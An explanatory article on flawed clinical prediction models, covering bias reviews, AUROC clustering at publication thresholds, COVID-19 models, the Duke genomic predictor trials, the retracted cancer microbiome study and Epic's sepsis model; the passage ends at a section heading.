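Readers who can't rerun an analysis might still test the model on their own patients if its authors have released it. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* checked 268 studies in leading radiology journals. Authors had released 73.3% of the regression models, which often fit in a small table of coefficients, but only 11.5% of the deep learning models, which are too large for such a table.

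Public data don't guarantee that anyone can repeat a study either. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes an attempt to rebuild 28 studies that predicted deaths using MIMIC, a public database of intensive care records. The team followed each paper's description of which patients to include, but for more than half of the studies, their patient count differed from the published one by over 25%. The descriptions were too vague for an outsider to work out who had been in the study.

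### Designs likely to inflate the score

An open paper can still be badly designed. In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) graded the methods of studies from 2018 and 2019. Their PubMed search returned 24,814 articles. They screened a random tenth and found 152 studies that built a prediction model with a machine learning method other than regression.

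Two reviewers rated 148 of 171 analyses, or 87%, as having a high risk of bias. The 152 studies had developed 1,429 models, and the reviewers graded one per study, either the model the study's authors recommended or, if they recommended none, the most accurate. Nineteen studies had also tested their model on outside patients, which brought the total to 171 analyses. The reviewers used a standard set of questions about the patients, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, and a high risk of bias in any one of these areas made the whole study high risk.

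Most of the problems were in the analysis. The reviewers judged that 85 of the 152 models (56%) were developed with too few patients who had the outcome, fewer than ten for each candidate predictor. A team with 60 deaths and 20 candidate predictors, for example, has only three deaths per predictor and can easily mistake chance patterns for real ones. In 62 studies (41%), the team handled missing data badly, for instance by dropping every patient with an incomplete record. Doctors tend to order more tests for patients who worry them, so patients with complete records may be sicker than the rest. In 59 studies (39%), the team did not deal properly with overfitting.

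The reviewers also rated 15 of the 19 external validations as high risk. The review excluded imaging models and models that used only genetic or molecular markers, so its 87% figure doesn't apply to radiology or genomics.

### Have the studies improved?

The conference papers and the 152 journal studies are now at least seven years old. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023) pooled 139 reviews that used the same grading tool and found little change in the ratings over time. *Evaluation of changes in prediction modelling in biomedicine using systematic reviews* found a few improvements. Studies became larger between 2015 and 2019, though not afterwards, and more teams validated their models internally. About half of the papers still gave no information on missing values.

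Reviews from 2026 report ratings similar to those in earlier reviews. *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis* rates 89.9% of its studies as high risk for how they tested their models. *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis*, on brain injury scans, rates all ten of its prediction studies as high risk. *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes*, on which women go on to develop type 2 diabetes, also rates all ten of its studies as high risk. These fields are small, and new reviews also count old papers, so the ratings would be slow to show an improvement in recent work.

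In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) ran a keyword search for papers that developed or tested clinical prediction models, and found 33 from 2001 and 4,354 from 2025. The share whose title or abstract described an external validation rose from a low of 1.3% in 2007 to 13.9% in 2025. The share that carried one out may be lower, because when Alpers and Westphal read 90 papers from 2021 that seemed to have an external validation, 18.9% only proposed one as future work. Because the field has grown, the number of papers with no sign of an external validation in the title or abstract has also risen, from 32 in 2001 to 3,750 in 2025.

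Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension*, drew on six earlier reviews and counted 162 models that predict who will develop high blood pressure. The reviews gave enough information to tell whether 94 of these models had been tested on patients from outside the study that developed them, and 21 of those 94 had. Only seven of the 162 had been tested this way more than once. The two researchers found no study of whether patients did better when doctors used any of the models.

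### Too many scores just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9

Researchers often call an AUROC above 0.7 "acceptable", above 0.8 "excellent" and above 0.9 "outstanding". These cut-offs have no scientific basis, but they give authors targets. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, looked for signs that authors were adjusting their analyses to reach them.

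White and colleagues reasoned that honestly reported AUROC values from thousands of unrelated studies should form a smooth curve. Some diseases are easier to predict than others, but nothing about disease would make 0.81 much more common than 0.79. In July 2022 they downloaded all of PubMed, and their program extracted 306,888 AUROC values from 96,986 abstracts. They removed values that were only the ends of confidence intervals, which left about 214,000. They also excluded values with a single decimal place, such as 0.8, because rounding alone would make those cluster at the cut-offs. They then counted the values in steps of 0.01 and compared the counts with a smooth curve.

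The counts jumped just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and fell short just below. The surplus ran to thousands of values.

Researchers can raise a model's score above a threshold in many ways. White and colleagues list a dozen, including dropping patients who are hard to fit, changing the definition of the outcome, trying different ways of filling in missing data, and picking the best random seed. Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.78, and the random data split typically moves the measured value by 0.03 either way. A single split would give 0.80 or better about a quarter of the time. A team that reports the best of five independent splits would reach 0.80 about three-quarters of the time. Some researchers who use these methods may believe they are following standard practice.

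The bumps could have other causes:

- Journals may reject papers with lower scores. White and colleagues tested this by looking only at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that doesn't select papers for novelty or impact, and found a similar pattern. But authors may also decide not to write up a model that scored 0.78, and this check can't rule that out.
- Authors may put only their best results in the abstract. The bumps remained when White and colleagues kept just the highest score from each abstract, but they did not read the full papers.
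- The program sometimes mistook a phrase such as "an AUC above 0.8 is good" for a result. Those errors fall on the cut-off itself, so removing them would make the jump just above it look sharper.

There is strong evidence of some deliberate or half-deliberate selection, but it doesn't show which papers are affected or how much selection there is. The surplus is a small share of all the scores, but selection could be more common than that, because nudging a model from 0.83 to 0.87 crosses no cut-off and so doesn't add to the surplus. The data also include ordinary regression models and single diagnostic tests, so the problem is not limited to machine learning.

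### What researchers gain by publishing

White and colleagues attribute the pattern to researchers who put a publishable result ahead of a good model. They cite a survey in which 45% of Australian researchers knew of colleagues who had rerun an analysis until it gave a "significant" result. In a survey of American statisticians, 48% said that someone had asked them to stress only the significant findings. Neither survey was specific to prediction models, but researchers who develop those models face the same temptation.

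It is also easy to make a new method look better than an old one. McDermott and colleagues point out that researchers routinely spend more effort tuning their own model than the one they compare it with. The comparison is then unfair even if all the data are real, and a reader can't tell from the final table of scores.

Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, blame a "publication-driven model development culture". They want leading journals to require external validation in large independent datasets and reporting of calibration and uncertainty. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo would prefer funding to go to testing the best existing hypertension models rather than developing more for populations that already have many.

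Wu and colleagues found that papers with both public data and shared code received on average 110% more citations than papers with neither. Openness may not have caused the difference, since well-known research groups may be both more open and more cited. Citation counts for the two sets of papers also overlap so much that an individual author may notice no benefit.

### The COVID-19 models

In 2020, researchers were working on an urgent problem with little data, and they had a ready audience for any model that seemed to work. Two large reviews examined the models they produced.

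In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers and preprints released between January 1 and October 3, 2020. Initial screening left 415, and a quality check left 61 (62 in the later journal version). They judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

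The reviewers first objected to the images. Many teams used public collections that other people had merged from earlier ones, so they could have duplicate scans without knowing it. Some used X-rays of young children as the examples without COVID-19, while the infected patients were adults. A network can get an excellent score on such data by telling children from adults, which is another of the shortcuts common in chest X-ray models. The reviewers' verdict covers more than data leakage, however, and Kapoor and Narayanan now count only 16 papers in this radiology review as affected by leakage.

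Laure Wynants and colleagues ran the other review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, as a living review, updating it as new models appeared. Early on, they described 50 models that predicted how ill a patient would become as "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic", according to *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*.

One of those 50 models predicted death from a score based on CT scans. Its developers tested it on 27 patients and reported an AUROC of 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.87 to 0.93. That interval is implausibly narrow for 27 patients. A standard formula gives an interval at least as wide as about 0.78 to 1, regardless of how many of the patients died.

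In a later update of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants and colleagues still rated every model as having a high or unclear risk of bias, though they considered two promising: the Jehi model for diagnosis and the 4C score for predicting death. Only 11 models (5%) had a calibration plot from an external validation.

By the final version, in July 2022, COVID-19 tests were easy to get, and the team had narrowed the review to models that predicted infection or its outcome. They had screened 126,978 titles and found 606 such models. They rated 545 as having a high risk of bias, 32 as unclear and 29 as low. The most common fault was too small a sample, which affected 408 models. According to White and colleagues, only seven of the 606 were potentially useful in practice. At least 22 models with a low risk of bias were therefore not among the seven.

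A more recent audit suggests that the machine learning papers were especially hard to judge. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* compares them with papers that used conventional statistics. About 90% of the conventional papers adequately described the source of their data, compared with 23% of the machine learning papers. No paper in either group justified its sample size.

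Both teams appraised papers without tracking whether hospitals used the models, so neither review shows whether the models it faulted were put into use. Arshi and colleagues found that other models have reached patients without external validation, and it would be unwise to assume that a pandemic made hospitals more cautious. Firm evidence of unsound models reaching patients comes from cancer trials and sepsis alerts.

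### Does a high risk of bias mean that a model is wrong?

The reviewers grade a study's methods, and a badly designed study can still produce a model that works. The minimum of ten patients with the outcome per predictor is a rule of thumb, and Andaur Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how many patients a machine learning model needs.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 across the four areas of the grading tool, which is very low.

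Low kappa values between reviewers may partly reflect how kappa corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two reviewers each rate 90 of 100 studies as high risk and agree on 84. Chance alone would produce 82 agreements, so kappa is only 0.11, even though the two reviewers would describe the field in almost the same way. But a tool that rates nearly every study as high risk is also poor at separating unusable studies from merely imperfect ones, and it could miss a real improvement.

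The share of studies rated high risk also depends on the tool and on which studies are included. The 2026 review used a newer version of the tool, made for AI, and rated all ten gestational diabetes studies high risk. An earlier review of the same subject used the original version and rated most of its 13 studies low risk. Only about a third of the studies overlapped, so the difference isn't all due to the tool.

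Suspicious results sometimes hold up when rechecked. Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, re-examined a published study that detected kidney disease in a small dataset. Near-perfect scores on data like these are a common sign of leakage. But the scores stayed high when Yang and Zhao repaired a faulty row, set explicit limits on what information the models could use, and compared nine types of model in repeated cross-validation.

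Even so, Yang and Zhao do not consider the models ready for patients. All 400 records came from one source, and 250 of them belonged to people with the disease, a far higher proportion than most clinics see. The recheck addressed the alleged leakage but did not show whether the models would work elsewhere.

The best reply to the objection is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to use the model. A high rating means the study can't support its own accuracy figure, even if the figure is right. The errors don't cancel out across studies, because overfitting, leakage and selective reporting nearly always push scores up. Alpers and Westphal list lower scores in external validation among the field's persistent findings.

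Auditors who checked results as well as methods have often found mistakes. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt eleven preterm birth studies, and all eleven lost most or all of their apparent accuracy. Fazekas and Kovács checked 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing and found inconsistencies in the reported scores of about 30%, according to *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026). Neither result gives an error rate for medicine as a whole, because the samples were not random and Vandewiele and colleagues chose studies they already suspected.

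Reviewers can be harsh on their own work too. In *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, Bašković and Pogorelić (2026) appraised ten studies of appendicitis in children, deliberately choosing stronger ones. Pogorelić had co-written one of the ten, and they rated it as high risk.

Cabitza and colleagues suggest treating any score that lacks rigorous external validation as an upper bound, reached under ideal conditions. A hospital that does this can assess a criticized model without deciding whether it is wrong. It has to ask whether the model would still be worth using if it performed noticeably worse than the paper reports, and then test it on its own patients.

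## How did faulty genomic predictors reach cancer trials and companies?

Doctors can rarely tell beforehand which chemotherapy drug will work for a particular patient. In October 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University in North Carolina reported in *Nature Medicine* that they could predict this from the activity of genes in the patient's tumour. By June 2007 Duke was enrolling patients in a trial that chose their treatment using one of the team's predictors. The predictors didn't work, but Duke didn't end the last of the trials using them until February 2011.

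### What the Duke team claimed

The team started with cell lines, which are tumour cells that laboratories keep growing. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) has a standard panel of 60 cell lines and publishes how they respond to each chemotherapy drug in use. For each drug, the team picked the most sensitive and most resistant lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and trained a model on those genes. The model would classify a patient's tumour as sensitive or resistant.

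This design is prone to overfitting, since the predictor for doxorubicin, a common chemotherapy drug, came from only 22 cell lines with more than 12,000 gene measurements each. But the researchers reported success with seven drugs, and *Discover* magazine named the work one of the top genetics stories of 2006. In 2007 the team added predictors for cisplatin and pemetrexed. With European colleagues, they suggested that their method could have raised the response rate in a group of breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%.

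### How two statisticians rebuilt the analysis

Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked two biostatisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to work out the details. The published description was too vague to follow, so they used the raw data and the published results to infer what the analysts must have done. *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) calls this "forensic bioinformatics". They spent about 1,500 hours on it, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Cancer research questioned*.

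For its cisplatin predictor, the Duke team had published a list of 45 gene measurements and a heatmap (a coloured grid of gene activity) but had not named the cell lines it used. Baggerly and Coombes plotted the listed genes in all 30 candidate cell lines and saw no difference between sensitive and resistant lines. When they replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data file, the lines split into two clear groups.

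They then guessed which cell lines the team had used, ran the Duke software, and counted how many of the genes it chose matched the shifted list. They tried changing the status of one cell line at a time and kept the change that added the most matches. The number of matches rose from 30 to 36 and then to 41, and the software reproduced the published heatmap exactly.

The software never produced the other four entries on the list. These included ERCC1 and ERCC4, DNA repair genes that the Duke team had cited as a biological reason to believe in the predictor. Two of the four could not have come from the team's data, because the type of gene chip used did not measure them.

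Baggerly later explained the one-row shift in a talk reported in Science Editor's *Forensic Bioinformatics*. The software needed a header row in one input file and none in another, but the team supplied headers in both. The table shows this error and two others that he and Coombes found.

| Error | How it arises | What it could do to a patient's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Gene list shifted by one row | An extra header pushes one file down a row, so the measurements in row 98 get the gene name from row 97 | A laboratory that builds the test from the printed list measures the wrong genes, and the result is no guide to which drug will work |
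| "Sensitive" and "resistant" swapped | Analysts enter the groups as 0 and 1 and mix up which is which | The doctor gives the drug to patients whose tumours resist it and withholds it from those it would help |
| Test samples duplicated | Analysts merge public datasets that overlap | The doctor trusts a predictor that has passed a weaker test than the paper reports |

The Duke researchers replied that nearly all these mistakes were clerical and had not affected the tests. This is plausible for the row shift, since the software seems to have picked the right rows and only the printed names were wrong. It is a poor defence of the swapped labels, because swapping the labels turns a predictor's AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. Baggerly and Coombes found at least one such swap for every drug they could check in more than one source.

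Two published corrections did not fix the doxorubicin data. The Duke team had reported testing its doxorubicin predictor on samples from 122 leukaemia patients, 23 of them sensitive and 99 resistant. The public source it cited had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. The team then posted a replacement list of 95 samples, of which 80 were distinct, and six of those were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

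The best AUROC reported for the breast cancer predictions was 0.943, for the drug cyclophosphamide, but Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 when they rebuilt them. Cyclophosphamide has no direct effect on cells in a dish because the body has to convert it into its active form first, so the cell lines couldn't be sorted into sensitive and resistant. The cell lines listed for this drug matched those for pemetrexed.

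The team also used three different formulas to combine predictions for several drugs. One added the probabilities of response to four drugs and subtracted their product. If each probability is 50%, this formula gives 194%, although a probability cannot exceed 100%. The team rescaled the results to fit between 0 and 1.

When Baggerly and Coombes applied the general method to the NCI cell lines without these errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

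### The trials and their patients

The main account of the trials is the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), which NCI requested after the case became public. The Institute advises the US government on health. It lists three trials at Duke in which a predictor chose the patient's chemotherapy:

| Patients | Drugs with a predictor | Opened or listed | Planned | Enrolled |
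|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin | June 2007 | 80 | 47 |
| Early lung cancer | Pemetrexed and vinorelbine | October 2007 | 117 | 24 |
| Early breast cancer | Doxorubicin and docetaxel | April 2008 | 270 | 56 |

The Institute's figures, which came from a Duke official, give a total of 127 patients for the three trials. Figures from Goldberg, Baggerly and Coombes (2010), in the newsletter *The Cancer Letter*, add up to 109 because they count 38 patients in the breast cancer trial. The Institute also found a fourth trial, at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, which enrolled four women with ovarian cancer. Its protocol cited the 2006 paper as the source of its predictors, though Moffitt's director said his own centre had developed them.

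The evidence behind these trials was thin even by the team's own account. They had tested the cisplatin predictor on ovarian cancer but reported no test on lung tumours before using it in lung patients. The only reported test of the pemetrexed predictor used 17 lung cancer cell lines. In March 2008 Potti wrote in a grant application that it was "probably a little bit premature" to use that predictor to sort patients. By then, the trial that used it for this purpose had been on the public register for five months.

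Duke's normal checks were weak in these trials. A genomics institute at the university ran them outside the usual supervision of Duke's cancer centre. The committee that reviewed their scientific merit apparently relied on journals having accepted the papers. Duke's ethics board believed that the predictors posed no significant risk because they were only used to choose between standard treatments. Some investigators had not disclosed that they held patents on the predictors or had financial ties to companies set up to sell them.

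### Why the warnings did not stop the trials

*Nature Medicine* published a critical letter from Baggerly and Coombes in November 2007, alongside a reply in which Potti and Nevins said that their method had worked again in newer studies. The same month, Baggerly and Coombes sent a letter about the cisplatin and pemetrexed paper to the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, which rejected it. In 2008 *Lancet Oncology* rejected their letter about the breast cancer study, and *Nature Medicine* rejected a second letter. They did not learn until 2009 that the predictors were already being used to guide treatment. That September they published their full case in a statistics journal, the *Annals of Applied Statistics*.

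Duke also had a warning from inside in spring 2008, as the breast cancer trial was starting, when Bradford Perez, a medical student in Potti's laboratory, wrote a three-page memo. Perez (2015) writes in *The Med Student's Memo* that he had raised his concerns with both Potti and Nevins and been told that they were a "difference of opinion". Documents described in The Cancer Letter's *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti’s Lab* (2015) show that deans heard about the problems in 2008, although the Institute of Medicine wrote in 2012 that nobody had alerted Duke's leaders through the university's reporting channels.

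NCI made the first effective challenge. In September 2009, its reviewers noticed that the protocol for another proposed trial, which would have used six of the Duke predictors, did not match the published studies, and they rejected it. They then discovered that Duke was already running similar trials. NCI contacted Duke, which suspended enrolment in October and commissioned a review from two outside statisticians.

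The review failed largely because the reviewers were given poor information. On 9 November Baggerly sent Duke a report showing that every tumour sample used to validate the cisplatin predictor was mislabelled or scrambled. At Nevins's request, Duke's leaders withheld the report from the reviewers, saying it might bias them. The reviewers therefore had the faulty data but not Baggerly's explanation of its errors. They also wrongly believed that no trial was using the pemetrexed predictor.

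The reviewers wrote that they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to repeat the work independently, but they judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed". In January 2010 Duke announced that it would restart the trials. By then it also had a licence agreement with CancerGuideDx, a company formed to market the predictors. There is no evidence that the licence influenced the restart, and the vice dean for research told the Institute of Medicine that she hadn't known of such financial interests at the time.

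Duke refused to release the review. Michael Cuffe, Duke's vice president for medical affairs, told The Duke Chronicle that Potti's published methods were unclear, so outsiders should not have expected to replicate the work. The same reasoning could be used to dismiss criticism of any badly described model.

In spring 2010 NCI found that it was partly funding one of the trials through a grant to Potti, which gave it grounds to demand the cisplatin data and code. Its statisticians could not reproduce the results. In June NCI told Duke to find the original data.

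The errors had been in print for ten months, but the trials were still open when *The Cancer Letter* reported on 16 July that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Three days later, 31 statisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to NCI's director asking for the trials to stop, and Duke suspended them again on 23 July. Cuffe said the false claim had changed "the balance of the equation" for him.

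A Duke statistician, William Barry, then traced the cisplatin data to their source. He found that the predictions matched the drug responses in the altered file but not the real measurements. Duke terminated two of the trials on 4 November 2010 and the third on 3 February 2011.

### What the misconduct findings and lawsuits settled

The US Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had altered data, though carelessness could explain a shifted row. NIH's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), which sets out the office's findings, reports that he reversed the recorded responses of 24 of the 133 breast cancer patients in one dataset. According to the Institute of Medicine, 12 responders were changed to non-responders and 12 non-responders to responders, so the totals remained 34 and 99. The changes could be found only by comparing the records patient by patient. The predictor passed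 its test on the altered data but failed on the real data.

In another file, he had reversed the record of whether the cancer came back for 46 of 89 samples. He had also told a funder that 6 of 33 patients in a study responded to a drug, but the study had enrolled four patients and none of them responded. Nine papers with false data were retracted after Duke's own investigation.

Potti settled without admitting or denying the findings. He agreed to work under supervision if he took up federally funded health research within five years. The settlement did not address Duke's responsibility (The Cancer Letter, *ORI’s Deal with Potti Doesn’t Address The Role Duke Deans Played*, 2015).

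Eight patients or their families sued Duke, Potti, Nevins and others in 2011, alleging that the trials were fraudulent and had exposed the patients to improper chemotherapy. Only two of the eight patients were alive when the case was filed. The parties settled in 2015 on confidential terms, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Duke lawsuit involving cancer patients linked to Anil Potti settled* (2015), so the case ended without a public ruling on whether the predictors had harmed anyone.

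### Fix the test, then confirm it, then use it

The Institute of Medicine's main recommendation concerned the order of work. It covers "omics" tests, which measure large sets of genes, proteins or other molecules at once. The report's summary, from the National Academies Press, divides development into steps:

1. The developers write down the whole computation, from raw measurements to final prediction, and lock it, so that nobody changes it afterwards.
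2. They apply the locked test to independent samples that played no part in building it. Where feasible, the people running it don't know the patients' outcomes. The developers also make the data and code available for others to check.
3. A certified clinical laboratory validates both the measurements and the computation.
4. Only then may a trial use the test to guide care. The Institute calls this point the "bright line". Anyone who changes the test after it must go back to validation.

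Locking a model has to include fixing the cut-off between "sensitive" and "resistant". If a model gives 20 patients different scores that are pure noise, there are 21 places to put the cut-off, and a team that chooses after seeing who responded will usually find one that looks better than chance. The Duke team used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours, so they can't have been testing one locked model.

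In exceptional circumstances, the Institute allowed developers to move on to laboratory validation without an independent set of samples, but the test still had to be fully validated before it guided care. This rule would have kept all three Duke trials from opening. The rule would not by itself have caught altered outcomes in a validation dataset, which is one reason the Institute also wanted outsiders to have the data.

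### Cancers identified by microbes that weren't there

A later case involved no finding of misconduct. In March 2020 Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that microbial DNA in tumours and blood could reveal which cancer a patient had. They used sequencing data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive covering 33 types of cancer and more than 10,000 patients. They compared the DNA and RNA fragments that had not matched the human genome with a library of microbial genomes, then trained classifiers on the microbial counts, and many of these classifiers were almost perfect.

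Abraham Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues re-examined the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023) and found two errors, the first of which was in the bacterial counts. Some published microbial genomes mistakenly include human DNA, so a leftover human fragment can match one of them and be counted as bacterial. In the three cancer types they rechecked, millions of human sequences had been counted this way, and they made up most of the bacterial total.

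The second error was in the normalisation, the adjustment that is supposed to make samples from different laboratories comparable. One common calculation adds half a read to each count, because zero has no logarithm. It then divides by the sample's total, multiplies by a million and takes the logarithm to base 2. In this simplified example with invented numbers, no patient has a single read from a certain virus:

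| | Total microbial reads in each sample | Reads from the virus | Value after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer A | 1,000,000 | 0 | log₂(0.5) = −1.0 |
| Cancer B | 100,000 | 0 | log₂(5) = 2.3 |

A classifier can now tell the cancers apart perfectly by checking whether the virus's value is above zero. The totals may differ only because different centres sequenced the two cancers. The *Nature* study's adjustment had more steps, but Gihawi and colleagues found that it produced the same kind of artefact, giving each cancer type its own values even for microbes with no reads. Holding out test patients did not expose the problem, because their data carried the same artificial signal.

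Poore, Knight and colleagues defended their conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024). They found that raw and adjusted counts predicted cancer type equally well within single batches of samples. They also found human contamination in only about 1% of the genomes in their library, and still saw differences between cancers after cleaning the library and removing more human DNA. This is a serious answer to the second criticism. But classifiers can also work on raw counts if the cancers differ in leftover human sequences or laboratory contamination, so good predictions don't prove that the microbes were in the tumours.

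*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024. By Gihawi and colleagues' count, more than a dozen other published studies had already used its data, and their results were probably invalid too. Knight and Poore had also co-founded a company, Micronoma, to develop blood tests for cancer based on microbial DNA. In early 2023 its lung cancer test received a "breakthrough device" designation from the US Food and Drug Administration, which speeds up the agency's review but is not an approval.

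Later sequencing work supports the critics. Salzberg's group extended the recheck to 5,734 whole-genome samples from 25 cancer types in the same archive. They found far fewer microbes than earlier studies had reported, and many of the reported species were absent. However, in *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (2025), Gihawi and colleagues examined genomes from patients in England and found a distinctive microbial community in colorectal tumours, but not in the other tumour types.

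### What exposed the errors, and how long it took

| | Duke predictors | Cancer microbiome |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | October 2006 | March 2020 |
| First public criticism of that paper | November 2007 | January 2023 |
| Retraction | January 2011 | June 2024 |

Each paper was retracted a little over four years after publication. Outsiders found the errors in both by comparing the public raw data with the data the authors had derived from them. Neither peer review nor later studies that seemed to confirm the results had revealed the errors.

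The delays came at different stages. Baggerly and Coombes questioned the Duke team within a month of publication, but the retraction came more than three years after their first published letter. They had to reconstruct undocumented steps, and Duke withheld both its data and its review. No one published a challenge to the microbiome paper for almost three years. Once critics examined it, they could compare the original and adjusted counts because the authors had released both, and the retraction followed in about 17 months.

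## How did a weak sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals?

The Duke trials enrolled just over a hundred patients, but a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis reached hundreds of American hospitals. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, included it in software the hospitals already used. In 2021, three years after the model's release, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it performed much worse than Epic's figures suggested. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the same version in August 2025.

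Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of adult hospital stays for sepsis in the United States at 1.7 million a year and cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, which any hospital has, but noticing it in time is hard. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the early symptoms are vague, and doctors can struggle to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

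Hospitals also have administrative reasons to want a warning system. International guidelines strongly recommend screening inpatients for sepsis, and federal agencies judge American hospitals partly on how they handle sepsis.

### A model that came with the record system

Epic built the first version from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems. The data came from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and Epic released the model in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a penalised logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. The inputs come from the patient's record and include antibiotics.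 The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight and left the choice to the hospital.

Epic's records cover 54% of patients in the United States, by its chief executive's count. A hospital that already used Epic's records system could use the sepsis model without connecting a separate program to its patient data. Epic also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to an investigation by the news site STAT, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments came from an "honor roll" programme that Epic launched in 2017. The programme still pays grants for adopting Epic's latest features, including $755,000 to one Louisiana health system, according to Becker's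 Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*, though that grant may have been unrelated to sepsis.

The evidence available to hospitals was Epic's own information sheet, which gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Few hospitals would have had another figure to compare it with. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that health systems commonly deploy sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients.

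### The Michigan test

In June 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They checked the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of six, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
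|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all patients but caught only 33% of those with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they ignored every repeat alert.

Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients the model caught. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

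### Epic's reply and the argument over definitions

In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before launch. It said their threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also argued that the model was meant for patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and that in real use it would probably have identified the 183 who might otherwise have been missed.

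The point about the threshold is weak. Six was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's hospital used it for its own alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67% of sepsis cases, would have missed more. The AUROC would have stayed at 0.63. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, since early treatment might have saved some of them. Whether that justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on what else the staff would have done with the time spent on them.

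The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which departments and hospitals apply differently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. If the model failed to flag a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or billed for, that would therefore not count as a missed case.

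The Michigan team combined two definitions of sepsis, based on those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare. These definitions also depended partly on doctors' decisions. One used diagnosis codes, but only for patients whose measurements also showed inflammation and organ dysfunction.

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. A later study by Cull and colleagues supports him. It defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, according to Dutta and colleagues. The dispute is then about which definition matters to a hospital, and a hospital gains little from predicting which patients its own doctors are about to diagnose.

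### Was the model ahead of the doctors or behind them?

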